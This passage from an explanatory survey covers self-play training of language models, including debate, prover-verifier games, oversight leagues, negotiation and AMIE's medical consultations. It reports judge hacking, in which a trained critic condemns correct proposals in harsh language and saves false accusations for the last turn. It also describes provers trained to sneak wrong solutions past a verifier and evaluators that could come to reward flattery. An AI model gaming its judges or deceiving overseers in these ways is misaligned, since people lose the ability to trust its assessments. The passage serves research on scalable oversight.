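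Human judges are also expensive, but a model that predicts human verdicts could judge most of the debates. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) points out that the debaters can use their own knowledge to predict what a person would say, so only the judge has to consult a person. If the judge needs a limited number of consultations, the human effort stays limited no matter how long the disputed computation is.

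### Why honesty might win, and why it might not

The method depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a player that lies against a strong opponent will usually lose, so both players should be honest at equilibrium.

As long as the judge doesn't change, it is part of the rules, and the two debaters play a zero-sum game. The minimax theorem then guarantees a minimum share of favorable verdicts to a debater that plays its equilibrium policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the winning answers are true. If the judge rules for confident falsehoods over hesitant truths, the equilibrium policy is to tell confident falsehoods.

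Irving and colleagues tested the claim on images of handwritten digits. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels, which the players took turns revealing, and picked whichever of the two digits fitted them better. When shown six random pixels instead, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. The honest player won 88.9% of the debates if the liar had to name its digit in advance, but only 74.4% if the liar could switch digits. Both players were search programs that looked ahead through possible games, so the experiment tested the game but not self-play training.

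Irving and colleagues also list reasons honesty might lose in a real debate. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence, but a debate follows one line of argument. Others depend on ideas that the judge doesn't understand. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks whether the claim holds for statements that are hard to check, and when the debaters are much more persuasive than the judge.

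Training could also cycle, as in the filter game. When both players are honest, they get no practice at exposing lies and may lose the ability. One of them can then go back to lying and win for a while. Training against past opponents may prevent this, but it isn't guaranteed to.

The order of turns can also put one player at a disadvantage. Irving and colleagues suggest having both players make their statements at the same time, playing every debate twice with the order reversed, or giving the disadvantaged player extra points.

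Proponents of this method admit that training a model to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous, but argue that its opponent earns reward for exposing a deception. This protection works only if the opponent can find the deception and the judge believes the explanation.

### Debates about hidden stories

In 2023, Anthropic trained debaters based on its Claude 2 model. The debaters argued about questions from QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. Each question had two possible answers, and each debater was assigned one to defend. Only the debaters could read the passage. Each wrote one argument without seeing the other's, and a program marked which of their quotations came from the text. A debater's reward was the judge's score for its own answer minus the score for the other one.

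The judge was also a model, and it learned from the correct answers while the debaters trained. Its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. Both figures are averages over the same set of weaker and stronger debaters, so the improvement came from training the judge. A judge that saw no arguments scored about 67%. A given judge was not clearly more accurate with stronger debaters, although the theory of debate requires it to be.

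In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found a small effect of this kind. They used the same reading test and trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had first trained on human verdicts and then left unchanged. Each debater gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech in reply.

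To train a debater, the method generated two versions of each of its speeches and continued the debate from both. The score of a speech was the judge's average confidence in that debater's side at the end. Training then used a loss like AdvGame's, except that the target depended on the size of the difference:

$$P(y_0\succ y_1)=\sigma\big(7\,(r(y_0)-r(y_1))\big)$$

Here *r* is the score. If one speech leads to 80% confidence and the other to 60%, the target is an 80% preference for the first. A difference of one or two percentage points therefore has little influence, but under the ordinary loss it would count as a clear win.

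The trained model's estimated win rate against an average debater rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, even though neither the debaters nor the judge had seen the correct answers during self-play. Arnesen and colleagues also trained "consultants", which argue for an assigned answer without an opponent. Training made the consultants more convincing too, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

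They then tried to find out why debate helped, by changing what the judge read.

| Format | What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One model's case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases side by side, written without sight of each other | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases side by side, with replies | 77% |

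Most of the advantage came from the judge seeing both sides. Debates helped the judge just as much without a second speech as with one, so refutation, the mechanism Irving and colleagues had relied on, seems to have contributed little.

The debaters may still have learned better habits by training against an opponent. After training, they quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters' win rates with the training judge also correlated more strongly with their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge (0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants). The consultants seem to have learned more tricks that worked only on the training judge.

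In both experiments the debaters argued for assigned sides, so the results show whether debates help a judge but not whether a chatbot learns to give better answers. The judge was also at a disadvantage because it couldn't read the story, and missing information is easier to overcome than a lack of ability.

### Prover-verifier games

Sometimes developers already know the right answers and want reasoning that people can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a large GPT-4-type model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people who had 45 seconds to check each solution made nearly twice as many errors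 as with the original model's solutions.

The game they designed to prevent this has a large prover and a small judge. The judge is called a verifier in the game's name, but it is a trained model that can be wrong. The prover plays two roles with shared weights, and in both it tries to convince the judge. Its solutions should be correct in the "helpful" role and incorrect in the "sneaky" role. The sneaky player acts as a critic of the judge by finding errors that the judge overlooks, and it never answers the helpful player.

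In each round, the judge first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using known answers and a mixture of solutions from all earlier rounds. The judge then stays fixed while the prover trains against it. Both models restart from their original weights in every round, so only the collection of solutions carries over, and each new judge trains on solutions that fooled earlier ones.

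Let *V*′ be the judge's score for a solution, minus the average score of the other attempts in the same role at the same problem (with the attempt itself included in the average). The prover's reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution suits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0\end{cases}$$

The helpful role is supposed to write correct solutions and the sneaky role incorrect ones. Either role loses a full point for an unconvincing solution. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the judge did not steadily become harder to fool. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the judge could tell them apart by style without looking for errors.

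With the first reward, the judge became more robust. The sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to fool it, and made subtler errors. The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy for people to check as the original model's, but its accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with a reward for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this lost accuracy a legibility tax.

Training worked well when the judge had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute, but was unstable when it had a ten-thousandth. A judge as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions were hard to read. One possible reason is that the sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself. Kirchner and colleagues did not fully tune training for the smallest and largest judges, so a wider range of sizes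 may work.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work. A solver first learns only to get the right answer. A second model, the translator, then learns to rewrite the solver's reasoning so that a small judge can check it, without changing the answer. If the solver was wrong, the translator loses reward for making the solution convincing. As before, a sneaky version of the translator tries to make wrong answers convincing.

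With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the solver answered 57.0% of the test problems correctly, and accuracy was 56.9% after translation. A single prover trained in the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that part of the gap may be because this prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, so the experiment shows that the loss of accuracy can be avoided, but not that the solutions stay legible.

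### Oversight leagues

Prover-verifier games need a correct answer for every training problem. An oversight league is a proposal for goals that nobody can write down or check against a correct answer, such as acting on human values. An agent and an evaluator that scores the agent's behaviour each improve by trying to outwit the other. The proposal borrows from AlphaStar's league and has not been tested.

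The proposal rests on the assumption that a capable enough agent can trick any fixed evaluator, so the evaluator has to improve at least as fast as the agent. The evaluator starts with good examples chosen by people, and every trick the agent finds becomes an example of what to reject. It also gets extra help to stay ahead, which could include training against simulated future versions of the agent or inspecting the agent's internal workings. Even a short period in which the agent is ahead counts as catastrophic under this proposal, because the agent might use it to make its advantage permanent.

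The main objection is that many evaluators fit the same starting examples. Suppose all the good examples are honest answers that also pleased the person who asked. An evaluator that rewards honesty fits them, and so does one that rewards pleasing people. The second would learn to reject clumsy flattery and become very hard to trick, but it would still reward the wrong thing. Competition between the players pushes the evaluator to be consistent, but nothing in the scheme ensures that it rewards what its designers intended.

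The proposal's author conceded that pressure from the agent might not be enough to lead the evaluator to accurate human values. The closest evidence comes from image generators trained in a similar contest, whose pictures become more realistic but still have visible flaws. Those generators also have many real images to compare against, whereas an oversight league has only its starting examples.

Another objection is that there may be no clear sense in which one player stays ahead, because players may have no single order of strength, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent can't trick a crude evaluator that rejects everything from that agent, even if it can trick a far more sophisticated evaluator.

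### Debate training on competition mathematics

In 2026, a research team trained debaters that could choose their own answers, which earlier experiments had not allowed. The proposer solved a problem from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition questions, and the critic argued against the solution. Both were Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters. The judge, a weaker Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, stayed fixed during training and never saw the correct answer.

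The team tested two versions of the game. In the short version, the judge read the proposal and one critique. In the long version, the proposer could reply, and the critic then had the last word. Both players reasoned in private before their first statement. The rewards were zero-sum.

Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 questions. Like Self-RedTeam, the method calculated advantages separately for each role. It did so within each group of eight debates about the same question. A run of 100 steps cost about $250.

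For comparison, the team trained the proposer alone in two ways. One used the correct answers as the reward, which should give the best possible result. The other used the judge's assessment of the proposal without a critique, which should give the worst.

#### Better proposals and a worse judge

The proposer became more accurate on new questions in all four runs. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate finished between the two comparison runs, as the team had expected. When the team repeated the experiment with the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, the four runs were hard to tell apart. This judge could already recognise correct solutions almost perfectly, so a critic could do little to improve its judgments.

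In the long version with the Llama judge, however, the share of the judge's decisions that were correct fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mostly because the judge rejected more correct proposals. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every proposal in strong, emotional language, repeating that it was incomplete or inadequate whether or not it contained a mistake. In the long version, the critic also learned to agree at first that the solution looked correct, then declare it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. This is judge hacking, because the critic earned reward by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of finding errors.

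The proposer kept improving while the judge got worse. This can happen because training compares attempts at the same question, so it favours correct solutions as long as the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the proposals are correct. At first, the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so 75% of its decisions are right. Once the critic has become harsher, the judge accepts only 20% of the correct proposals and 5% of the wrong ones. Just 57.5% of its decisions are now right, but a correct proposal is still more likely to be accepted than a wrong one.

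The signal is weaker, however, because the gap between the two acceptance rates has shrunk from 50 points to 15. If the critic could persuade the judge to reject everything, the gap would be zero and the proposer would stop learning. The runs didn't reach that point, and they don't show whether longer training would.

#### Causes and possible repairs

The team blames two features of the game. First, the critic always gets a higher reward when the judge rejects the proposal, and it gets no reward for being honest. Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid this by letting both players choose their positions, but this critic must oppose every proposal, including correct ones. Second, the critic speaks last, so the proposer can't answer its final accusation.

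The team suggests a fix for each. The critic could receive a large penalty whenever the proposer shows that a critique is false, or both players could write their final statements at the same time. The penalty would create a new problem, because the judge would have to decide when a critique is false. The team has not established whether such changes would make the game robust or only lead the critic to find subtler tricks. The team expects the behaviour in other models and tasks with the same rules, because it appeared with both judges.

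In mathematics, the false critiques arguably don't matter, because users see only the proposals and developers can check those against known answers. But debate is meant for tasks where developers can't do this. On such tasks, a developer would see the critic winning more often and would have trouble telling whether it was finding more errors or inventing them. A few test questions with known answers would help, if the critic behaved the same way on those.

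The evidence for better proposals is also thin. The comparison used one run of each kind, with one random seed. The team had spent more effort improving the debate instructions than the proposer-only ones. The debate instructions also told the debaters to seek the truth, and the team didn't test how much that contributed. No run kept the critic fixed while the proposer trained, so the runs can't show whether the critic's learning helped.

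### Does the critic need to learn?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, examined this question in 2026 without changing any model's weights. It imitated training by generating many replies and selecting those the judge rated highest, a method called best-of-*n* selection. A larger *n* means more replies to choose from, and so stronger pressure to win.

Suppose there are *N* solutions to a problem, ranked by the judge's score from 1 (the worst) to *N* (the best). If *n* of them are drawn at random, with repeats allowed, the chance that the solution with rank *k* is the best one drawn is

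$$P(k)=\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^{n}$$

The first term is the chance that no better solution is drawn, and the second subtracts the chance that every solution drawn is worse. With 50 solutions and *n* = 1, each has a 2% chance of being selected. With *n* = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance.

Arcadia applied this selection to both players. For every question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. The judge scored each pair by the probability it assigned to the solution being correct. The critic's selection favoured critiques that led to low scores, and each solution received an average score against the critiques selected this way. The proposer's selection then favoured solutions with high averages. Arcadia measured how often the selected solution was correct. In a longer version, the proposer also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique, which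 brought the total to about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question.

The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model. The 28 questions came from three sets with verifiable answers: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and formal proofs from miniF2F. Arcadia chose questions that Sonnet solved sometimes but in no more than 60% of its attempts.

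#### A critic helps, but a stronger one makes no measurable difference

Without a critic, selection by the judge raised accuracy on the visual puzzles by about 20 percentage points. But on the programming problems, the proposer won more often while being correct less often, another case of judge hacking. With an ordinary critic added, and no selection among its critiques, the judge accepted fewer solutions, and the selected ones were more often correct. A critic also helped with the formal proofs.

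Rebuttals raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles, but lowered it on the proofs, where they helped the proposer win with wrong answers. To check whether debate helped only because it used more text, Arcadia let the proposer think for as long as the longest debate. Debate was still better than the extra thinking on programming and puzzles, but worse on proofs.

Neither selecting the strongest critiques nor selecting the strongest rebuttals measurably changed average accuracy in any of the three sets. Results were similar with other debaters and judges, and with 30 questions chosen at random from those Sonnet sometimes got right.

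The effect varied between questions, which the average doesn't show. Stronger critics did help on five of the ten programming problems, mainly because they were better at finding an input that made the program fail. On another problem, even the strongest critiques contained no working counterexample, and selecting them made the result worse.

One successful critique shows that the judge may have understood little. The problem asked for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree with several equal branches. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. For a tree with two branches of length one, the formula gives 6. In a weak critique, the critic also calculated 6 and found no fault, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In a strong critique, the critic calculated 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The right value is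 5: one step to reach the first end, then four more on average to reach the other. The critic was right that the formula was wrong, but its own value was wrong too. Selection rewarded the critique for convincing the judge, which here happened to lead to the correct decision.

#### What the null result can bear

The study leaves open whether training a critic is useful. Stronger selection relies on fewer of the 50 critiques, so the estimates are noisier where an effect should be largest. On programming problems with rebuttals, selecting stronger critiques seemed to help slightly, but the uncertainty was too large to tell. The questions may also have been too easy. Even with an ordinary critic, the proposer's accuracy kept rising as selection increased, which left little for a better critic to correct.

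Sonnet also wrote its critiques without reasoning first. It often raised several supposed flaws and withdrew them one by one before finding a real one. By then, the judge had reason to doubt Sonnet. A critic that could reason privately first might gain more from selection. The main judge had to answer in one word, but a test on programming problems with a judge that could reason led to the same conclusion about critics.

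Selection also works on one question at a time, so it can pick out a harsh critique that the model happened to write, but it can't teach the model to be harsh in general. The critic in the mathematics runs learned that general habit, so a method that leaves the weights unchanged could easily miss both the worst and the best effects of training a critic.

A follow-up analysis suggests that the ordinary critic did so well because each solution's score was an average over many critiques, even when there was no selection among them. Averaging evened out the judge's errors and improved accuracy a lot. Using the same number of critiques to find the most damaging one added very little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. A developer might therefore get most of the benefit by asking an untrained critic for several critiques and averaging the judge's scores. The mathematics runs gave the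 proposer a single critic's case in each debate and trained that critic throughout. Repeating them with a frozen critic would show whether the proposer can improve as much without the false accusations.

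## Does self-play work when the chatbots share a goal?

In most conversations, the speakers' goals at least partly overlap. A doctor and a patient both want the right diagnosis, and two people dividing up belongings both lose out if they never agree. Chatbots can practise such conversations with each other, but self-play loses the minimax guarantee of a minimum average score against any opponent when the goal is shared.

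### Good and bad conventions

Suppose two chatbots must each pick plan A or plan B without seeing the other's choice. If both pick A, each earns 10 points. If both pick B, each earns 6, and if they differ, both earn nothing. Both picking A and both picking B are Nash equilibria. When both pick B, a chatbot that switches to A alone gets 0 instead of 6, so neither has a reason to switch, although both would gain by switching together.

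The convention the chatbots learn depends on how often they pick A at the start. If the partner picks A with probability *p*, choosing A earns 10*p* on average and choosing B earns 6(1 − *p*). Training therefore favours A only if *p* is above 0.375. A pair that starts by picking A 30% of the time will settle on B.

Good conventions can also be incompatible. If both plans were worth 10 points, one training run might settle on A and another on B. Each pair would get a perfect score, but a player from the first run would score nothing with a player from the second. People have their own conventions, so a chatbot that cooperates perfectly with its copy may still fail to cooperate with a person.

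One advantage of a fully shared reward is that players who take turns learning can't go in circles like the attacker and defender in the filter game, because any change that raises one player's score raises the other's equally. But they can still get stuck at a low score.

### One negotiation game with three payoffs

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested how much the payoff matters by changing only the payoff in a game called Deal or No Deal. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each has private point values for the items and can score at most 10. They exchange messages until one submits a private list of the items it wants. The other must then submit its own list without further discussion. If the two lists together account for every item exactly once, the players score points for their items. Otherwise both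 get zero.

If the first player's items are worth *X* points to it and the second player's are worth *Y* to the second, the first player's reward is

$$R_1 = X+\lambda Y$$

and the second player's is *Y* + λ*X*. Suppose a deal gives them 7 and 5 points. With λ = 1 the game is cooperative and each earns 12. With λ = 0 it is mixed: they earn 7 and 5, so each wants the larger share but still needs a deal. With λ = −1 it is zero-sum and they earn 2 and −2.

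Liao and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for up to ten rounds without showing it any example games. In each round, two copies of the model played 500 games, which produced 1,000 transcripts because each game was recorded from both players' points of view. A program kept the transcripts with above-average rewards, and the model learned to imitate them. The new version then played the next round. To test the models with human partners, the researchers recruited 60 online workers and paid them for every point they earned.

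| Payoff | Score with a copy (before / after) | Score with people (before / after) | Games with a copy that ended in a deal | Games with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.7 / 12.1 | 4.6 / 11.6 | 6.8% / 91.0% | 32.7% / 64.0% |
| Mixed | 0.4 / 5.8 | 0.8 / 4.9 | 6.8% / 96.4% | 13.3% / 76.5% |

These gains are large, and most carried over to games with people. For comparison, an untrained GPT-4 playing with a copy of itself scored 8.8 in the cooperative game and 4.3 in the mixed one. The cooperative score with people peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round, while the deal rates in the table come from after the tenth. The cooperative score with people also started higher, because people helped the untrained model by suggesting which items to ask for, which they had less reason to do in the mixed game.

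#### Learning the rules or learning to negotiate?

The untrained model failed mostly because it couldn't play properly. It broke the rules in 56% of cooperative games, and it also invented items and contradicted its own offers. After training, it broke the rules in less than 1% of games, and the share of messages with false or inconsistent statements fell from 24% to 4%.

There is little sign that the model also became a better negotiator. In the mixed game with people, dividing the average score by the share of games that ended in a deal gives about 6.0 points per deal before training and 6.4 after. When Liao and colleagues looked only at games with a deal, the correlation between rounds of training and score against people disappeared. They concluded that almost all the improvement came from reaching a deal in more games.

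The cooperative game shows a possible drawback of practising with a copy. A deal is Pareto-optimal if neither player could score more without the other scoring less. After training, about 98% of the deals between copies were Pareto-optimal, but only 59% of the deals with people were. The models had learned to write longer messages, often with their exact point values. A copy can make full use of such a message, but people sometimes didn't read to the end.

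Imitation alone achieved similar results. In the mixed game, a model that learned from 300 human games scored 4.8 with people, compared with 4.9 from self-play. Two rounds of self-play then raised its score to 5.7, and a third lowered it slightly. In the cooperative game, imitating games played by GPT-4 gave a score of 11.0. Self-play raised this to 11.7, but the score fell to 10.5 in the third round. Self-play therefore made up for a lack of examples, but it added much less when a few hundred were available.

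#### The zero-sum version

Only one version failed, and it was the only one covered by the minimax guarantee. The models learned to reach deals with copies of themselves, but they didn't improve against GPT-4, and in early trials they routinely failed to reach deals with people.

The guarantee means very little in this game. Either player can hold both rewards to zero by never agreeing to anything, so the value of the game is zero, and a chatbot that never makes a deal already secures that value. Such a chatbot is safe but useless, like the defender that refuses every request. The payoff also left the models with little to learn from, because so few games had a positive reward. Liao and colleagues had to supplement the training data with games that ended in a deal worth zero.

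Their results show that self-play can work without the guarantee, at least for a short time. Bots trained on the same game in 2017 had drifted away from ordinary English. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for such drift, or that stronger language models are less prone to it. They also suggest that a model trained on text by many different people may behave like a population of partners even when it talks to itself. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, though the falling scores in later rounds fit the idea that ten rounds were too few.

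### AMIE: five roles in a medical consultation

*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to diagnostic conversations, which are much harder. It introduced Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), built from the company's language model PaLM 2. The team had almost 90,000 transcripts of real medical visits for training, but these left out many conditions and were full of interruptions and slang. So they had AMIE generate more conversations by playing five roles, with the same weights but different instructions and information for each.

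1. **The case writer** receives the name of a disease and 60 passages from a web search about its typical patients, symptoms and treatment. After PaLM 2 removes irrelevant passages, the case writer invents a patient with a medical history, a diagnosis and a treatment plan.
2. **The patient** sees this case, answers the doctor's questions honestly and asks its own.
3. **The doctor** knows nothing about the case. It must find out what is wrong by asking no more than two questions at a time.
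4. **The moderator** reads the conversation as it goes on and decides whether it has ended. It should end when the doctor has given a diagnosis and a plan and the patient has no more questions, or when one of them says goodbye.
5. **The critic** knows the correct diagnosis and tells the doctor how to improve. It checks for empathy, repeated questions, factual accuracy and whether the questions lead towards the right diagnosis.

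Unlike the critic in a debate, which earns reward when a proposal fails, AMIE's critic earns no reward from the doctor's mistakes, so it isn't the doctor's opponent.

#### The inner and outer loops

In the inner loop, the doctor restarts the consultation twice with the same patient, using the critic's advice. It can still see its earlier attempts, so it begins with information a real doctor wouldn't have yet. A revised conversation may therefore include questions that a real doctor couldn't have thought to ask at that point. The inner loop changes the conversation but not AMIE's weights.

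The outer loop changes the weights. AMIE's developers fine-tuned PaLM 2 on existing medical data at first and added the revised conversations in later rounds. Each round produced 11,686 conversations, four for each of 613 common conditions and two for each of 4,617 rarer ones. AMIE learned to predict both the doctor's and the patient's replies, and the new version played all five roles in the next round.

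In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) also discarded conversations in which the doctor failed to find the right diagnosis. This is the same basic method as in Deal or No Deal, where the model imitated its own successful games. The filter is fairly objective because the correct diagnosis is known. Empathy and professionalism are harder to check, so for these the method depends on the critic's instructions and AMIE's ability to follow them.

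#### What can be credited to self-play?

The published test compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians. Trained actors played 159 patients, and each patient consulted both AMIE and a physician by text chat, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were also more accurate than the physicians'.

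This is strong evidence about AMIE as a whole, although the physicians weren't used to consulting by text chat. It doesn't isolate the effect of self-play, because the study included no version of AMIE without it. AMIE had also learned from real consultations, exam questions and medical records, and it worked through three steps of reasoning before every reply. Any of these might explain its advantage.

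A second analysis makes it even harder to credit self-play. When AMIE read the physicians' conversations instead of its own, its diagnoses were about as accurate. AMIE was therefore no better than the physicians at getting information from patients, but it was better at interpreting what they said. The simulated consultations gave AMIE practice at both skills, but only questioning needs a conversation to practise. The analysis can't rule out that AMIE would have been worse at questioning without self-play.

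The direct evidence covers only the inner loop. Tu and colleagues compared 1,142 simulated conversations with their revisions after one round of criticism. On average, AMIE graded the revisions higher on all four measures of quality. Its rankings of the consultations with actors had agreed with specialists' rankings about as well as specialists agreed with one another, so its grades deserve some weight. The comparison shows that criticism improved the training conversations, but it didn't test whether training on them improved AMIE.

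The simulated patients were also less varied than real ones. In further simulations, AMIE handled many personality types but had significant difficulty with patients with poor English literacy.

#### Later versions of AMIE

Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, extended the simulated consultations to several visits by the same patient. They also replaced PaLM 2 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, added reinforcement learning from human and AI preferences, and gave AMIE a second agent that planned treatment using clinical guidelines. In 100 scenarios, specialists judged AMIE's treatment decisions to be no worse overall than those of 21 physicians, and more precise. Because so much changed at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-play either.

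The first version of AMIE tested with real patients had no medical fine-tuning. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro with detailed instructions. They used conversations with simulated patients to improve the instructions but did not change the model's weights. At a Boston clinic, 100 patients chatted with AMIE before an urgent appointment while a physician watched. The physician never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and among its top three in 75%. Independent raters found AMIE's diagnoses and plans similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's staff, though the staff's plans were more practical and cost-effective.

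In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a version of AMIE that talks to patients by video. It runs on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its developers tested it on simulated patients as they built it. Physicians who assessed the consultations rated AMIE as good as or better than other physicians at history-taking, examination, diagnosis and treatment, but the actors who played the patients preferred the physicians for rapport.

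The best evidence for AMIE in a real clinic therefore comes from a system that never trained on its own consultations. Self-play may have helped the weaker PaLM 2 learn skills that newer models already have. If so, the benefit of self-play depends on how much the starting model still has to learn, as it did for GPT-3.5 in the negotiation game.

### Training with simulated users

AMIE's patient is a simulated user, a model that plays the person a chatbot is meant to serve. Using one saves the cost of recruiting people for thousands of practice conversations. If the simulated user is a separate model that never changes, the training isn't self-play. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) suggested using simulated users before testing or fine-tuning with people.

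*Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026) describes a system that trains a chatbot against a user whose policy also changes. Its data covers persuasion, emotional support and bargaining, so the chatbot's and user's goals only partly overlap. A model labels what the user believes, wants and intends, and another signal measures how rational the conversation is. In the persuasion task, the chatbot's success rate and reward rose from one round of self-play to the next.

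Because the training depends on these labels, the researchers had people check them. On 160 partial conversations, the labels for the user's beliefs scored an average of 4.62 out of 5 for consistency with the text. The automatic rationality scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with human scores. These checks make the reward more credible, but the rising success rate is harder to interpret. Both players were changing, so the chatbot may have become more persuasive, or its user may have become easier to persuade. Testing every version of the chatbot against the same fixed set of users would help separate these effects.

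A chatbot doesn't always learn more from a more difficult partner. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) varied how much of the simulated user's reply reached the chatbot and kept the rest of the training the same. None of the training schedules that withheld information made the chatbot better at helping uncommunicative users than training with forthcoming users did. A likely reason is that the chatbot needed the missing information to earn the reward, so even a good question could go unrewarded.

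Another approach is to train the simulated user instead. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that models trained on the user's side of real conversations behave more like real users than an assistant told to play one. *TRACER* (2026) starts with this kind of training, then has the simulated user talk to a fixed assistant and rewards the user according to how closely the course of the conversation follows that of a real one. This keeps the simulated user's behaviour close to that of humans and prevents the pair from inventing their own convention, but the assistant learns nothing until a developer trains it with the finished user.

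## Why do language and conduct drift during self-play?

When chatbots earn reward only for succeeding together, their language doesn't have to make sense to anyone else. A private code that works between the two players earns as much reward as ordinary English, so their language can gradually lose its usual meaning or grammar, which is called language drift.

A signalling game makes this precise. A sender *s* describes an object *o*, a receiver *r* names the object from the description, and both get the same reward *R*. Let σ be any relabelling of the words, such as swapping "cat" and "dog". If the sender applies the relabelling and the receiver reverses it, the reward stays the same:

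$$R\big(o,\;r(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(s(o))))\big)=R\big(o,\;r(s(o))\big)$$

Even 25 words can be matched to 25 meanings in about 10^25 ways. Models that have learned English start with one of these matchings, but the reward doesn't correct them when they depart from it. If the sender misuses a word and the receiver guesses the intended meaning, training makes both more likely to do the same again. Grammar can also decay, because a word such as "the" rarely affects whether the partner succeeds.

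### The 2017 negotiation bots

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues ran into this problem in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), using the negotiation game that Liao and colleagues later gave to GPT-3.5. They trained a small network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then had it practise with a copy of itself. When both copies kept learning, their messages diverged from human language. They therefore froze one copy, which kept it limited to the language it had learned from people. They also trained the other copy for one round on human conversations after every four updates from reward.

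Some drift remained. The model's perplexity on people's messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86, meaning that it predicted them slightly less well. Lewis and colleagues point out that this may reflect different bargaining decisions rather than worse English. Because both safeguards were in place, the result doesn't show how far two learning partners would have drifted.

### Translating through English

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measures drift directly with a translation game. A French-to-English model translates the caption of a photograph, and an English-to-German model translates the result into German. The French-to-English model earns more reward when its partner gives the correct German caption a higher probability. Both models had already learned translation from real texts. The researchers had a correct English version of every caption, which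 they used to grade the English translations but not to train the models.

The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a correct translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | German result | English messages |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 16.3 | 27.2 |
| Only the English-to-German model learns | 22.4 | 27.2 |
| Both learn | 24.5 | 12.4 |
| Both learn, with a picture reward | 26.2 | 14.2 |
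| Both learn, with a reward for likely English | 26.9 | 21.6 |
| Both learn, with both extra rewards | 27.9 | 23.7 |

Without extra rewards, the German translations improved by 8 points while the English ones lost 15. Most of the German improvement didn't require drift, because letting the French-to-English model learn as well added only about two points to what its partner achieved by learning alone.

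One caption described an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The English message began "a old teaching black" and ended by repeating "table", but the German translation still mentioned a man. In one run, the model began using "punk" to mean "child", although nothing in the training data connected the two words. "Punk" appeared in 15 of the 35 test captions whose correct English version contained "child". The models dropped punctuation and small grammatical words more than nouns, probably because these were less useful for the partner's translation.

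The reward for likely English came from a separate language model that scored each message without seeing the French. This improved grammar but couldn't ensure the right meaning. For example, "Democracy is a political system" is good English but doesn't describe a photograph of two elephants and a lion. The picture reward addressed meaning by measuring how well another model could match the message to the photograph. With both rewards and a language model trained on captions, the English score reached 26.2, close to where it had started.

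Each extra reward improved the German without reducing success at the task. Lee and colleagues suggest that the picture reward helped by restricting the players to languages tied to what the photographs show. Designers of ordinary conversations seldom have such a convenient check on meaning.

### Choosing what to say

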